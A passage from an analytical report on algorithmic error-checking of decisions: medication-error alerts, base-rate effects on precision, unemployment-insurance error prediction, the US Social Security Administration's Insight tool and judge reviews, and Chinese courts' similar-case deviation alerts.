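Hauskrecht and colleagues traced some of the false alerts in the heart-surgery study to facts that appeared only in written notes, as with the patient who could not have heparin because of bleeding. Others arose because the program modelled each order separately. If a doctor replaced the usual drug with a less common alternative, the program could report the usual drug as missing. It also did poorly with drug interactions and with laboratory tests that doctors order together as a panel.

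The program also had trouble with treatments that take several days. One patient with a new mechanical heart valve was switching from heparin to warfarin, another drug that prevents blood clots. The program recommended stopping the warfarin because a blood test showed strong anti-clotting activity. The level was high, but not too high for someone with a mechanical valve.

Most of these causes would have close equivalents in a benefit office. A claimant may receive one supplement in place of another, or be partway through a transfer between schemes, and a program that scores each payment separately would report something missing. The researchers expect better models and fuller records to raise the true alert rate. That seems plausible for substitutes and panels, which are already in the records, but less plausible for reasons that nobody recorded.

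All of these evaluations used old records, so they could not measure how doctors respond to alerts on a busy ward. A randomised trial that plans to enrol 3,000 patients began in Pittsburgh in June 2025 and is due to end in June 2027. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, an intensive-care clinician first checks each alert against the patient's record and contacts the treating team only if the alert seems relevant.

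Syfrah (2025), another copy of the entry, reports about 30 alerts per unit per day, of which about 5 reach the treating team. That is about one in six, far below the 52 per cent in the earlier study, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the trial deliberately withholds some alerts to see what doctors do without them.

### Outlier alerts for prescriptions

Programs that look for unusual prescriptions have reached higher precision. *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system* (2017), on the US government patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises a study of 747,985 outpatients' records. The program raised 15,693 alerts. Reviewers read the charts behind 300 of them and confirmed about 75 per cent of those 300.

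A follow-up, *Using a Machine Learning System to Identify and Prevent Medication Prescribing Errors* (2020), reports a review of 300 alerts randomly sampled from 10,668 at two academic medical centres. Because the sample was random, its result is a fair estimate for all the alerts, which the Pittsburgh figure is not. The reviewers found 92 per cent of the alerts accurate based on the coded fields of the record, but only 79.7 per cent clinically valid. The gap of 12 points is a rough measure of how often an alert fits the coded data but is not clinically valid for the patient. The hospitals' existing rule-based system would not have raised 68.2 per cent of the alerts.

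A similar program ran live on one hospital ward for 16 months. It flagged 0.4 per cent of medication orders, and the ward's staff considered 85 per cent of the alerts valid. Doctors changed later orders after 43 per cent of all alerts, so about half of the valid alerts led to no change. In 60 per cent of the alerts, the ward had already dispensed the drug and the patient's condition had changed since. Benefit decisions can go out of date in the same way, which is a reason to score them again when a claimant's circumstances change.

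The high precision is probably due in part to how rarely these programs raise an alert. Conventional drug-safety systems are much less selective, and Hauskrecht and colleagues cite studies in which doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the systems' warnings. Not all overridden warnings are false, because doctors who see too many warnings begin to dismiss valid ones too.

A less encouraging study in Montreal by Hogue, Chen and colleagues (2020) had 25 hospital pharmacists rate 12,471 medication orders and 1,356 complete lists of a patient's drugs as typical or atypical. The program they were testing did poorly on single orders and satisfactorily on complete lists, possibly because a single order contains too little information to show whether it is atypical.

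### Why rare errors mean many false flags

Suppose the invented benefit office, which made 2,000 wrong decisions out of 100,000, buys a better program. The new program flags 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and only 3 per cent of the right ones.

wrong decisions flagged = 0.60 × 2,000 = 1,200

right decisions flagged = 0.03 × 98,000 = 2,940

precision = 1,200 / (1,200 + 2,940) = 1,200 / 4,140 = 29 per cent

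Seven in ten flags are false, and the program still misses 800 errors. This may look like a contradiction, given that it flags so few of the right decisions. But right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small share of them is a large number of files. Statisticians call the share of errors among all decisions the base rate. If p is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of right decisions that the program flags, then

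precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The next table keeps the program the same and changes only the base rate, again for 100,000 decisions.

| Decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions flagged | Right decisions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 300 | 2,985 | 9% |
| 2% | 1,200 | 2,940 | 29% |
| 10% | 6,000 | 2,700 | 69% |
| 20% | 12,000 | 2,400 | 83% |

A precision figure from one organisation is therefore a poor guide to precision at another unless their error rates are similar. Precision will also fall as an office corrects the faults it finds, even if the program works as before.

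A precision of 29 per cent can still be useful. Staff read between three and four flagged files to find one error, compared with 50 files picked at random. If the office wants fewer false alarms, lowering f is the best approach. Cutting f from 3 to 1 per cent raises precision to 55 per cent, while raising recall from 60 to 90 per cent raises precision only to 38 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies when a language model checks decisions against written rules instead of past cases. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on 213 randomly sampled prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. The model made false statements about 19.7 per cent of the prescriptions when it worked without the drugs' official package inserts, and about 4.7 per cent of them when it had the inserts.

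Senior pharmacists, who had not seen the model's output, judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. The model flagged 77, including all 62, so its precision was 81 per cent and its recall 100 per cent. With so few errors in the sample, the true recall could be as low as 94 per cent. The sample contained no dangerous drug interactions, so the study could not test whether the model finds them.

The error rate in this sample was 29 per cent. The model wrongly flagged 15 of the 151 sound prescriptions, or 9.9 per cent. If a program in the benefit office flagged errors and correct decisions at the same rates as the model, it would find all 2,000 errors but also flag about 9,700 correct decisions, so 17 per cent of the decisions it flagged would be wrong.

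### Unemployment insurance

The best evidence from outside medicine comes from unemployment benefits in the United States, where state agencies decide the claims. Federal rules require auditors to investigate a random sample of these decisions, so researchers have a large set that people checked whether or not the decisions looked suspicious, which the hospital studies lacked. *Using artificial intelligence to identify administrative errors in unemployment insurance* (Young, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2022) used about 780,000 audited claims from 2002 to 2018. The auditors found no error in 80.7 per cent of them, an overpayment in 9.6 per cent, an underpayment in 7.6 per cent and an error unrelated to payment in 2.1 per cent.

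The programs in this study learned from the auditors' findings which claims tend to contain errors. An outlier check has no confirmed errors to learn from and instead computes a deviation score from past decisions. The study therefore tests how well recorded facts can predict errors when audit results are available for training. An office without audit results would probably do worse.

Young and colleagues trained seven models on 80 per cent of the claims and used them to sort the remaining 20 per cent into the four categories. CatBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the mistakes of the ones before, performed best, beating all four deep-learning models. Logistic regression, a simple standard method, found 1.5 per cent of the overpayments and almost none of the underpayments. It still sorted most claims correctly, because labelling every claim "no error" is right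 about 80 per cent of the time.

The researchers also tried two ways of making CatBoost more sensitive to rare errors. One was to change the training penalties so that misclassifying an underpayment counted about 11 times as much as misclassifying a sound claim. The other was to add artificial examples of the rarer errors to the training data.

| Version of CatBoost | Overpayments: precision and recall | Underpayments: precision and recall | Sound claims flagged |
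|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% and 49% | 69% and 17% | 2% |
| Changed penalties | 34% and 82% | 24% and 50% | 47% |
| Artificial examples | 68% and 45% | 55% and 18% | 3% |

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about 193 of every 1,000 claims contain an error. The standard version flags about 85 claims, 69 of them with errors, and misses 124 errors. With the changed penalties, the model flags about 545 claims, 167 of them with errors, and misses only about 25. Staff then have to reread more than half of all claims, so the program no longer saves much work.

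In every version, the model was worse at finding underpayments than overpayments. Young and colleagues offer two explanations. Underpayments may be random errors with no pattern to learn, or the audit rules may lead auditors to search harder for overpayments, so that some underpayments are missing from the data. The second would not be surprising, since Congress has passed several laws that push states to find overpayments but none for underpayments.

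The choice of model also affects how much the state and claimants each gain from checking. Finding overpayments saves public money, while finding underpayments gets benefits to people who are entitled to them and may badly need them. A manager who looked only at overpayments might choose a program that rarely detects wrongful refusals. Young and colleagues recommend counting all kinds of error when comparing programs, and using the result to help human auditors choose files rather than to decide claims.

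The main results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers split the claims at random, so the model could learn from claims from the same year as those it was tested on. An office checking this week's decisions would have fewer same-year claims to learn from. The researchers also trained the model on earlier years and tested it on the next one, which they call a more realistic setting.

### The errors outside the flagged files

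If staff at the benefit office reassess all 4,140 flagged decisions and find 1,200 errors, they still do not know how many errors are in the other 95,860 decisions. Recall would be 60 per cent if there were 800 and 10 per cent if there were 10,800, and the flagged files would look the same either way.

A program could therefore miss most errors and still produce results like those from Pittsburgh and from the outpatient prescription alerts. Checking the unflagged files takes a lot of staff time. With 800 errors among 95,860 unflagged decisions, staff would read about 120 files for each error they found.

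Recall figures exist only where somebody paid for unflagged decisions to be read too, as with the unemployment audits, or where the sample was small. The small pneumonia study by Hauskrecht and colleagues reported a precision of 50 per cent at a recall of 53 per cent. The sample had 23 anomalous decisions, so the method found about 12 of them with about 24 flags. A few different judgments would have changed both figures noticeably.

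### Who decided that it was an error?

In nearly all of these studies, experts judged whether a decision was wrong, and nobody checked whether the patient came to harm. Outcomes would be an uncertain guide anyway, since many patients recover despite a missing order and others get worse under perfect care. But expert opinion also has weaknesses, and they affect the precision figures.

Experts often disagree about whether an alert is useful. In the heart-surgery study, pairs of physicians agreed about an alert's usefulness 59 to 80 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. Many of the "true" alerts may therefore have been judged true by two votes to one, and a different panel could have produced a different rate. Judgments also vary with experience. In the study by Liu and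 colleagues, two junior pharmacists working without the model found only 34 of the 62 prescriptions that their seniors considered inappropriate.

The Pittsburgh physicians also knew that they were looking at alerts, which may have made them more inclined to see a problem. One experiment suggests how large this effect can be. In *A Probabilistic Model for Reducing Medication Errors*, experts judged about 1,600 prescriptions that a statistical program had scored for appropriateness. They called 13.5 per cent of the prescriptions inappropriate without seeing the score and 17.1 per cent when they could see it, and seeing it also brought their judgments closer to the program's. The experiment cannot show whether the score helped them notice real errors or whether they showed automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests even against other evidence.

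A benefit office applies a legal standard, so many errors are obvious once someone reads the file. For example, the software may have used the wrong rent or left out a child. Claims like those of Mashaw's marginal claimant are harder to judge, because a grant and a refusal would both be accurate. If a staff member reassesses such a claim and changes the outcome, that doesn't show the first decision was wrong. Counting every changed outcome as an error would make the program look more precise than it is, so staff should record whether the first decision was wrong or just one they would not have made.

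## What did the US Social Security Administration learn from comparing decisions?

In the disability programme of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), people decide every claim on its merits. Since 2008, the agency's appeals office has recorded its reviews of those decisions in a form that software can compare. The comparisons mostly revealed why errors occurred. Judges habitually took shortcuts when applying the rules, and some rules were unclear. How much the decisions improved is less clear, because nearly all the evidence comes from inside the agency.

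A state office decides each claim first. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration and then for a hearing before one of about 1,500 administrative law judges. The last stage inside the agency is the Appeals Council, which can correct a judge's decision or send the case back for a new one. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) reports that in one region in 2018, one judge granted 8 per cent of claims and another granted 98 per cent. Hearing offices assign cases to their judges at random, and the spread in grant rates across the country was far too wide to be due to chance.

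### Recording the steps of a decision

Members of the Appeals Council had seen the same mistakes for years but had no figures to prove it, because their analysts described each case in free text. The agency did publish an accuracy rate based on small random samples. Ray and Sklar (2019), who were both executives at the agency, recall in *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program* that this rate was high and hardly ever changed. They distrusted it because such a steady rate would mean that new training, policies and technology made no difference to quality.

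The council's members first drew the disability rules as a decision tree. The tree has five main questions, answered in order: whether the claimant is doing substantial paid work, whether the impairment is severe, whether it is as serious as those on an official list, whether the claimant could still do a former job, and whether the claimant could do any other job. Including the smaller questions under these, the tree has about 2,000 possible outcomes.

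In March 2008 the council built the tree into a case analysis tool. The tool grew to more than 500 questions, and reviewers answer those that apply to the case. Ray and Lubbers (2015) explain in *A Government Success Story* that the council did not want the tree to dictate conclusions, since many steps require judgment. The reviewer checks whether the judge followed the required steps and used judgment where the rules call for it. This can reveal that a judge skipped a step even when the result was right.

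The tool covered only decisions that the council reviewed, and most of those were refusals that claimants had appealed. To find wrongful awards as well, the council set up a quality division in 2010 to audit random decisions, mainly awards that nobody had appealed. The division examined between 3,500 and 7,100 cases a year, enough for reliable figures for each region but far too few to assess individual judges.

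### Heat maps and outlier judges

With the answers in a database, staff could draw heat maps, which are tables that use colour to show where errors are concentrated. In one example, each row is a reason for sending cases back, each column is a federal district court, and each cell shows the percentage of cases that the court sent back for that reason, with darker shading for higher percentages. A dark row suggests a rule that many judges misunderstand, or that the agency and the courts interpret differently, while a single dark cell suggests an issue specific to that court. Appeals staff made similar maps for hearing offices. They also presented the differences between courts to federal judges, most of whom had never seen detailed data about their own decisions.

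In 2011 the office added focused reviews, in which experienced analysts read a set of decisions by one judge. It usually chose judges who were at least two standard deviations from the average on some measure, which is about one judge in 20 if the figures follow a bell curve. The reviews were meant to give the judge feedback. Most of the unusual patterns had nothing to do with fraud.

This method compares judges with one another, so it depends on their having similar caseloads, which random assignment helps ensure. In Huntington, West Virginia, one judge took a particular lawyer's cases and approved more than 3,000 of them in return for bribes, while the office received awards for its output. The judge could take these cases because the agency had switched off the software control that enforced random assignment, allegedly to speed up the work. The quality division and the agency's data scientists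 did identify an irregular pattern in the judge's work, but according to Ray and Sklar this did not start the criminal investigation.

### Shortcuts and unclear rules

*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the appeals office found nearly all errors were inadvertent. Judges who decide hundreds of cases a year develop rules of thumb that let them skip parts of the required analysis. These rules usually lead to an acceptable result, so a judge has little reason to notice when one fails. For example, a judge might assume that people with a certain back condition can do desk work and stop checking how long each claimant can sit.

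Sending cases back had done little to change these habits, so the office gave judges a web page showing why their cases came back, with a short guide to each problem and the underlying law. Judges could also compare their figures with those of colleagues.

Other errors came from the rules themselves. Ray and Sklar point to mental impairments, where the rules classify limitations as "moderate", "marked" or "extreme" without defining those terms well. Two careful judges can therefore read the same medical file and reach different conclusions about what work the claimant can do. Training does little when a rule is unclear, so the office proposed policy changes and made hundreds of changes to its procedural manual.

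The agency also found that quality fell markedly among judges who decided more than 960 cases a year, and it capped caseloads at that number. Below that level, judges who decided more cases did not generally do worse work.

Ray and Sklar measure progress by the agreement rate, the share of a judge's reviewed decisions that the council neither reversed nor sent back for reasons within the judge's control. The rate rose from between 70 and 80 per cent to nearly 90 per cent by 2015. This fits their view that feedback works, but the agreement rate is a weak measure of accuracy. The council reviewed few decisions by each judge, and its standards may have changed during that time. Judges may also have learned to write decisions that the council would accept, without deciding more claims correctly.

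### Grouping cases and predicting awards

The appeals office also compared cases to organise its work. Staff normally took cases in random order and had to move from one part of the law to another. In a pilot, a clustering program sorted pending cases into small batches by facts such as the claimant's age, impairments and home state. The same people handled the same cases, but in an order that let them apply what they had just looked up to the next case.

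The two published accounts report gains of different sizes. Ray and Sklar report that processing time fell by nearly 12 per cent and quality improved by 7.5 per cent. Engstrom and Ho report that productivity rose by 7 per cent and errors fell by 12.5 per cent. The figures may have been swapped in one of the accounts. Managers could choose whether to use the batches, so the branches that used them may already have differed from the others.

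Another program estimated how likely each claim awaiting a hearing was to succeed. It applied naive Bayes, the same simple model as in the pneumonia study, to the claim's recorded characteristics. Managers moved claims that were likely to succeed to the front of the queue so that disabled people would get their money sooner.

The model predicted awards in 10 per cent of cases, when the usual rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5 to 3 per cent. That usual rate cannot cover all hearings, since only about a dozen judges in the country granted fewer than 10 per cent of their claims, so it probably describes a narrower group of cases. On these figures, the model would predict awards in 100 of every 1,000 cases, but only 25 to 30 would end in one. Even if it found all of those, at least 70 of its 100 predictions would be wrong. These mistakes do little harm if the model is used only to order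 a queue, but if it were used to check decisions, staff would have to reassess a large number of correct refusals.

The office did not show adjudicators the predictions, to avoid prejudicing the outcome. This guards against automation bias and also lets the agency use the decisions to test the model. If adjudicators followed the predictions, their decisions would match them whether or not the predictions were right.

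A related model worked more like an outlier check. It looked for claims that judges had dismissed on procedural grounds, such as a missed hearing, even though the facts resembled those of successful claims. Many of these claimants were too ill to meet the procedural requirements. The dismissals may each have followed the rules, but they denied benefits to people who were entitled to them.

### How Insight checks a draft

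Insight, the agency's best-known tool, began in 2015 as a proposal by Kurt Glaze, an SSA lawyer with an interest in computer science. It checks the text of a disability decision for about 30 kinds of problem. Appeals staff run it on decisions that judges have already issued, and hearing office staff run it on drafts, which they can still correct.

The program first extracts the findings and reasons from the text, then retrieves the agency's records on the claimant. One check compares the age rule cited in the decision with the claimant's date of birth. Another compares the limitations the judge accepted with the official description of a job the judge thinks the claimant can do. If the judge accepts that a claimant can't stand for long and then names a job that requires standing for long periods, the program flags the inconsistency and links to the relevant policy. The staff member decides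 whether there is a real problem and what to do about it.

Most of this checking compares decisions with rules rather than with similar past cases. Insight's developers did have staff label thousands of past decisions, but they used these to train the program to recognize how judges express their findings. The agency's policy remained the standard of correctness.

The two methods catch different errors. Suppose a draft applies the rule for claimants under 50 to a woman of 56. Insight can flag this even if judges have made the same mistake in every similar case, whereas a comparison with those cases would give the decision a low deviation score. If a judge instead refuses a claim although colleagues granted 95 of the 100 most similar ones, and writes an internally consistent decision that cites all the right rules, comparison flags the refusal. Insight probably doesn't, because it doesn't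 read the medical records and so cannot detect whether the judge gave too little weight to a doctor's report.

Rule checks are also easier to act on, because the flag points to a particular sentence and policy. But the rules must be precise enough to program, and someone has to update them when the law changes. Ray and Sklar say that Insight correctly identifies more than a third of the issues for which the Appeals Council sends cases back, so by their estimate it could still miss well over half.

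### How good is the evidence?

In *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), the SSA Office of the Inspector General examined two internal studies of the software. The larger study covered about 50,000 cases at the appeals office during the first five months in which all analysts could use the software.

| Measure | Analysts using Insight | Analysts not using it |
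|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases returned to the analyst because of poor quality | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Users also finished a case 4.7 days sooner on average. But analysts chose whether to use Insight, and did so 55 to 60 per cent of the time. More careful analysts may have been keener to try it, or analysts may have used it on cases that suited it. A higher number of recorded errors could also include false ones that the program suggested.

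The other study looked at only two of the flags and found that their precision was above 86 per cent. This figure cannot be compared with the precision of an outlier check, because a flag counted as correct if the decision contained the defect, even if the claimant got the right result.

The agency had even less evidence from the hearing offices. It hoped that better drafts would reduce the number of cases sent back, but it recorded little beyond how often staff ran Insight and what the program flagged. After the agency had spent over $3.4 million on Insight, the Inspector General could not determine whether it had improved decisions or reduced the number sent back.

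The Inspector General also surveyed staff. Of the 274 respondents who had used Insight, 74 per cent found its flags useful and 80 per cent found them accurate, though 49 users commented that the flags were not material to their review. The agency's policy office had never checked whether the flags reflected policy correctly. The Inspector General recommended that the office do so, and that the agency measure whether Insight was achieving its goals and decide whether to make it compulsory for appeals analysts. The agency agreed to all three recommendations.

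Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy as limited. The admission is credible because Glaze created Insight and Ray led much of the earlier work, so both had reason to present the tools favorably. The agency could have learned more by randomly choosing which staff or cases got Insight first. Random selection similarly allowed researchers to study quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

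### The agency's tools in 2025 and 2026

The Social Security Administration (2024) listed Insight in its inventory of AI systems as a source of real-time alerts for staff at hearings and appeals. TMF's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes more recent federal funding for the agency's case processing system and for a tool that analyses medical language. Such a tool could help with the medical evidence that Insight does not read, but it also brings software closer to judging whether someone is disabled. The *Phase One Report* (2025) of the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits concludes that the agency needs further principles and guardrails for using AI in disability decisions.

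By 2026 the Social Security Administration had renamed the technology "super intelligence". Its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* offers a strategy, a compliance plan and a public list of current and planned uses. Differences between judges remain a concern. In September 2025, after encouragement from Congress, the Inspector General revisited the subject of a 2017 audit in *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates*, which reviews factors that might explain why some judges grant so many more claims than others.

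## What happens when judges must justify departing from similar cases?

The Social Security Administration compared its judges after they had decided cases, and used the results mainly for feedback. Chinese courts use software to compare a judge's draft decision with those in similar past cases, and it issues an alert if the draft departs from them. The judge still makes the decision, but may have to explain the departure to the court's leaders. The alerts respond to a real inequality, because a defendant's sentence depends partly on which judge hears the case. But a judge can avoid the explanation by deciding as others have, which reduces the number of alerts whether or not it improves the judgments.

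### From a search to a warning

In its 2014–2017 reforms, China's Supreme People's Court promoted a policy of "similar judgments for similar cases". *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (Du, 2019) explains that judges should apply the same standards as earlier cases from their own court, cases from the court above it, and other cases with guiding significance. A 2017 opinion requires judges to search for similar cases before giving judgment.

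Guidelines issued in 2020 limit this search to judgments of the Supreme People's Court and of courts in the judge's own province. Jiang and Sun (2024) interpret the limit as an admission that judgments differ between regions. Their study of regional differences in sentencing, *司法正义的区差规律*, found that judges in richer regions regard a crime involving the same sum of money as less serious. A national comparison could therefore flag sentences that are normal in the judge's region.

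In 2012, Shanghai's courts had a program that showed judges similar cases. Li and Tian (2017), in *中国法院信息化发展报告*, a report on court technology, describe a further step in which the program warns judges when their judgment differs from earlier ones, so that they check it again. The high court of Jiangsu province has a version for criminal sentences. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), an overview of AI in criminal justice, it computes a "deviance ratio" between its predicted sentence and the judge's, and issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. If the ratio is the difference divided by the prediction, a 36-month sentence where the program predicted 24 months has a ratio of 0.5.

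### Who sees the warning

A reminder that only the judge sees is very different from one that goes to a superior. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating intervention in Chinese justice*, traces how court leaders came to be involved. Before 2015, a judgment was not valid until a leader, such as the head of a division, had signed it. A reform that year took this power away and made judges responsible for life for the quality of their cases. But leaders had to go on supervising four types of case:

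- disputes involving groups that may affect social stability
- difficult cases with a large impact on society
- cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one
- cases in which someone has reported the judge for a violation

An outlier decision can therefore reach the same desk as a politically sensitive one.

In Yibin, a city in Sichuan, a platform screens case files for these four types of case and sends any it finds to a court leader. The leader has to choose a response from a list, and the platform records what the leader chose or that the leader did not choose. The leader can read the file, attend the hearing or ask the judge to report, but cannot change the ruling. A leader who disagrees with the ruling must send the case to a meeting of professional judges, whose advice is not binding, or to the adjudication committee, the court's higher decision-making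 body. National rules from 2021 also let leaders ask a judge to reconsider.

Supervision has since tightened. In *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, Fan (2025) reports that the courts now encourage leaders to review judges' drafts and have introduced indicators of trial quality.

Shanghai's "digital court" began in 2023 with programs that flag defects in cases for supervisors. A later tender by the city's high court, *上海“数字法院”（二期）-数助办案子系统建设项目采购需求*, adds a system to help judges while they work on a case. The system scores past cases for similarity and shows the judge only those scoring 70 or more. The court also ordered 11 models to keep criminal penalties consistent, covering matters such as fines for fraud and suspended sentences for intentional injury. Another function compares the results when different judges handle a series of cases between the same parties.

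Some of the Shanghai alerts put little pressure on the judge. If the program finds a wording fault in a document about to go out, the judge can correct it or ignore the warning. If the judge does nothing for 24 hours, the document goes out anyway.

### How much does the judge matter?

Chinese sentencing guidelines give judges a lot of discretion. For example, they allow a reduction of 10 to 50 per cent for an offender aged 16 or 17, so a judge can take between one and five years off a starting point of ten years. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, measured how much judges differ in using this discretion. The data covered 47,655 defendants whom 340 judges in Beijing's lowest-level courts sent to prison between 2014 and 2020 for one of five common offences.

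The study first divides the variation in sentences into variation between judges and variation among the cases of the same judge. The judge's share is

ρ = σ²(judges) / (σ²(judges) + σ²(cases))

For theft this is 18.08 / (18.08 + 214.20), or 7.8 per cent. The square root of the variance between judges gives the typical difference in months.

| Offence | Defendants | Share of variation due to the judge | Typical difference between judges | Judges more than two standard deviations from average |
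|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 23,300 | 7.8% | 4.3 months | 7.3% |
| Fraud | 6,300 | 6.1% | 11.2 months | 6.1% |
| Intentional injury | 12,835 | 11.3% | 4.8 months | 8.8% |
| Robbery | 1,763 | 7.0% | 10.3 months | 7.7% |
| Causing a traffic accident | 3,457 | 5.3% | 2.8 months | 6.9% |

The judge's share of the variation in sentences does not convert into a share of the sentence itself. The figures in months are therefore a better guide than Wu Yuhao's illustration, which presents a 10 per cent share as a swing of about four months on a three-year sentence. The judge's share is largest for intentional injury, perhaps because these cases often involve family quarrels, provocation or fault on the victim's side, which judges can weigh very differently.

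The second step finds the judges who stand out. A regression predicts each sentence from the recorded facts, such as the sum stolen or a confession, and estimates how many months each judge adds or subtracts. The study then converts this figure to a common scale:

z = (judge's deviation − average deviation) / standard deviation of all judges' deviations

Depending on the offence, 22 to 28 per cent of judges were more than one standard deviation from the average, and 6 to 9 per cent were more than two. For every offence, harsh judges outnumbered lenient ones among those beyond two standard deviations. Across offences, 27 judges were more than one standard deviation harsher than average for at least two offences, and 7 for at least three. A judge who is harsh only on fraud may read one rule differently from colleagues, while harshness across several offences suggests a different view of punishment.

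These results support focusing on the judges whose sentences differ from the rest. If most judges already sentence much alike, a stricter guideline would take discretion away from all of them to correct a few. Wu Yuhao proposes leaving the majority alone and finding out why the others differ, partly through interviews, much as the American agency did in its focused reviews. Under this proposal, a deviation doesn't prove error, and the algorithm can't be the only basis for assessing a judge. Judges must also know about the check and be able to object to it.

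On a bell curve, about 5 per cent of judges lie more than two standard deviations from the average however much they differ, so the finding that only a few judges stand out does not by itself show whether the differences are serious.

Some judges will also look extreme by chance. The judges who tried robberies sentenced 11 robbers each on average, and a single judge's sentences typically varied by about 37 months. An average of 11 sentences can easily be off by up to about 11 months (37 / √11), which is as large as the typical difference between judges. For theft, with 85 defendants per judge, the same calculation gives less than two months. A court that wants to target a few judges should therefore start with the offences they try most often.

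### Consistency and control

There are other arguments for the alerts besides unequal sentences. Li and Tian point out that a judge can know only a limited number of cases, and that lawsuits have multiplied while the number of judges has barely grown. Shenzhen judges, who work with an AI system, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, according to Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. That is about three every working day, which leaves little time to look for comparable cases. Papagianneas also cites research finding that decisions became less consistent after the 2015 reform gave judges more independence.

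There is little evidence on how often the alerts are right. The theft experiment described earlier dealt only with finished judgments. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, another study of sentencing deviations, trained a neural network on 460,486 records, but had legal experts examine only two of the judgments it flagged.

Zhou (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视*, objects to the policy itself, arguing that no two cases are ever exactly the same, so a court that treats every difference in punishment as unjust will also condemn reasonable ones. In Zhou's view, a difference is acceptable if the punishments remain in proportion.

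Other critics are more concerned with how the alerts affect judges. Drawing on fieldwork and court documents, Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* that judges must justify deviations to court leaders before they can proceed, which Luo calls "a presumption against independent reasoning". The court's internal authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar. Judges start with the outcome the system recommends and then look for precedents to support it. One provincial high court described the change as going from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

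Fan (2025), in *被敞视的法官*, makes a similar point about digital supervision in general. When supervisors can see every step of a case, judges follow the rules more closely, but their judgments may become uniform only in form.

Papagianneas describes the platforms as part of a political system that leaves ordinary disputes to the law but reserves the power to intervene when the party-state's interests are at stake. Court leaders are also party members with political responsibilities, and automatic screening helps them find sensitive cases early. The platforms also constrain these leaders. Yibin's rules forbid them to give judges oral instructions, and the platform records what they do. Judges may therefore be better protected from informal pressure by their leaders, but also more closely watched.

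Whether conformity counts as a failure depends on the court's goals. Papagianneas and Junius (2023), in *Fairness and justice through automation in China’s smart courts*, note that scholars often treat the loss of dissent as an unwanted side effect when it may be one of the goals. But conformity is a problem for an organisation that compares cases to find wrong decisions.

### How the check changes what it measures

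An alert can affect a judge in two ways. It gives information, which helps a judge who overlooked something. If it also requires an explanation, it makes departing more costly, even for a judge who overlooked nothing. Roughly speaking, a judge will depart if

p × b > c

where p is the judge's confidence that departing is right, b is how much the judge cares about getting this case right, and c is the trouble of defending the departure. Raising c discourages careless departures, but it also discourages sound ones in small cases. Two months more or less for a minor theft may not seem worth a report to the head of the division, although it matters a great deal to the defendant.

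Suppose that, without alerts, the judges in a court would depart from comparable cases 500 times a year, rightly in 300 cases and wrongly in 200. The table shows what might happen to those 500 cases under two kinds of alert.

| | No alert | Only the judge sees the alert | The judge must justify the departure to court leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to depart, and departs | 300 | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong to depart, but departs | 200 | 80 | 50 |
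| Total departures | 500 | 380 | 170 |
| Right to depart, but conforms | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Wrong judgments | 200 | 80 | 230 |

When judges must justify departures, departures fall by two-thirds, but wrong judgments increase. Most of the wrong judgments now match the comparable cases, so the program does not flag them. A court that measures quality by the number of flags would therefore report a great success. With different numbers, requiring justification could do more good than harm, but the number of flags would fall either way.

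Conformity also makes past cases less useful as a standard. Wu Yuhao defends collective practice by arguing that many judges, each responding to local conditions, together arrive at a sensible level of punishment. For instance, if repeat offending becomes less of a problem, they may all move towards the lower end of the permitted increase for repeat offenders. This argument works best if judges form their views separately. If they all look up earlier sentences first, a hundred matching judgments may be mostly copies of a few early decisions.

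The people responsible for software that decides benefit claims may feel this pressure too. If managers evaluate a development team by the number of flags, the team can reduce that number by making the software follow past decisions more closely, including the wrong ones.

### The evidence for conformity

Luo's fieldwork is the most direct evidence that judges feel the pressure, but it is qualitative and does not show how many judgments they changed as a result.

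Judges in Jiangxi province have been similarly reluctant to disagree. When a higher court overturns a judgment there, the province's platform asks the original judge to agree or object. The Jiangxi high court itself reported this reluctance, and said that higher judges disliked objections. Papagianneas notes that reversals count against lower courts in their evaluations. The option to object does little good if judges are afraid to use it.

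Court leaders provide perhaps the best example of a check changing what it measures. The 2015 reform required a record of every intervention in a judge's case. Studies that Papagianneas reviews found that leaders then hesitated to intervene, but also avoided recording the interventions they did make. Both responses lower the number of recorded interventions, and the records do not show how much each contributed.

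Wu and Lin's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* comes closest to measuring the effect. It studies Shanghai's 206 system, which finds similar cases and recommends sentences. Judges accepted 75.8 per cent of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with the system's help, compared with 65.6 per cent of those made without it. Prosecutors also found it very hard to depart from the system's recommended sentence after seeing it.

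This fits the idea that people conform, but there are other explanations. The recommendations may have been better, or prosecutors may have used the system in easier cases. Judges can use the system too, so both sides may have been following the same number. The study also measured agreement between prosecutors and judges, not accuracy, and it did not test what happens when a judge has to justify a departure.

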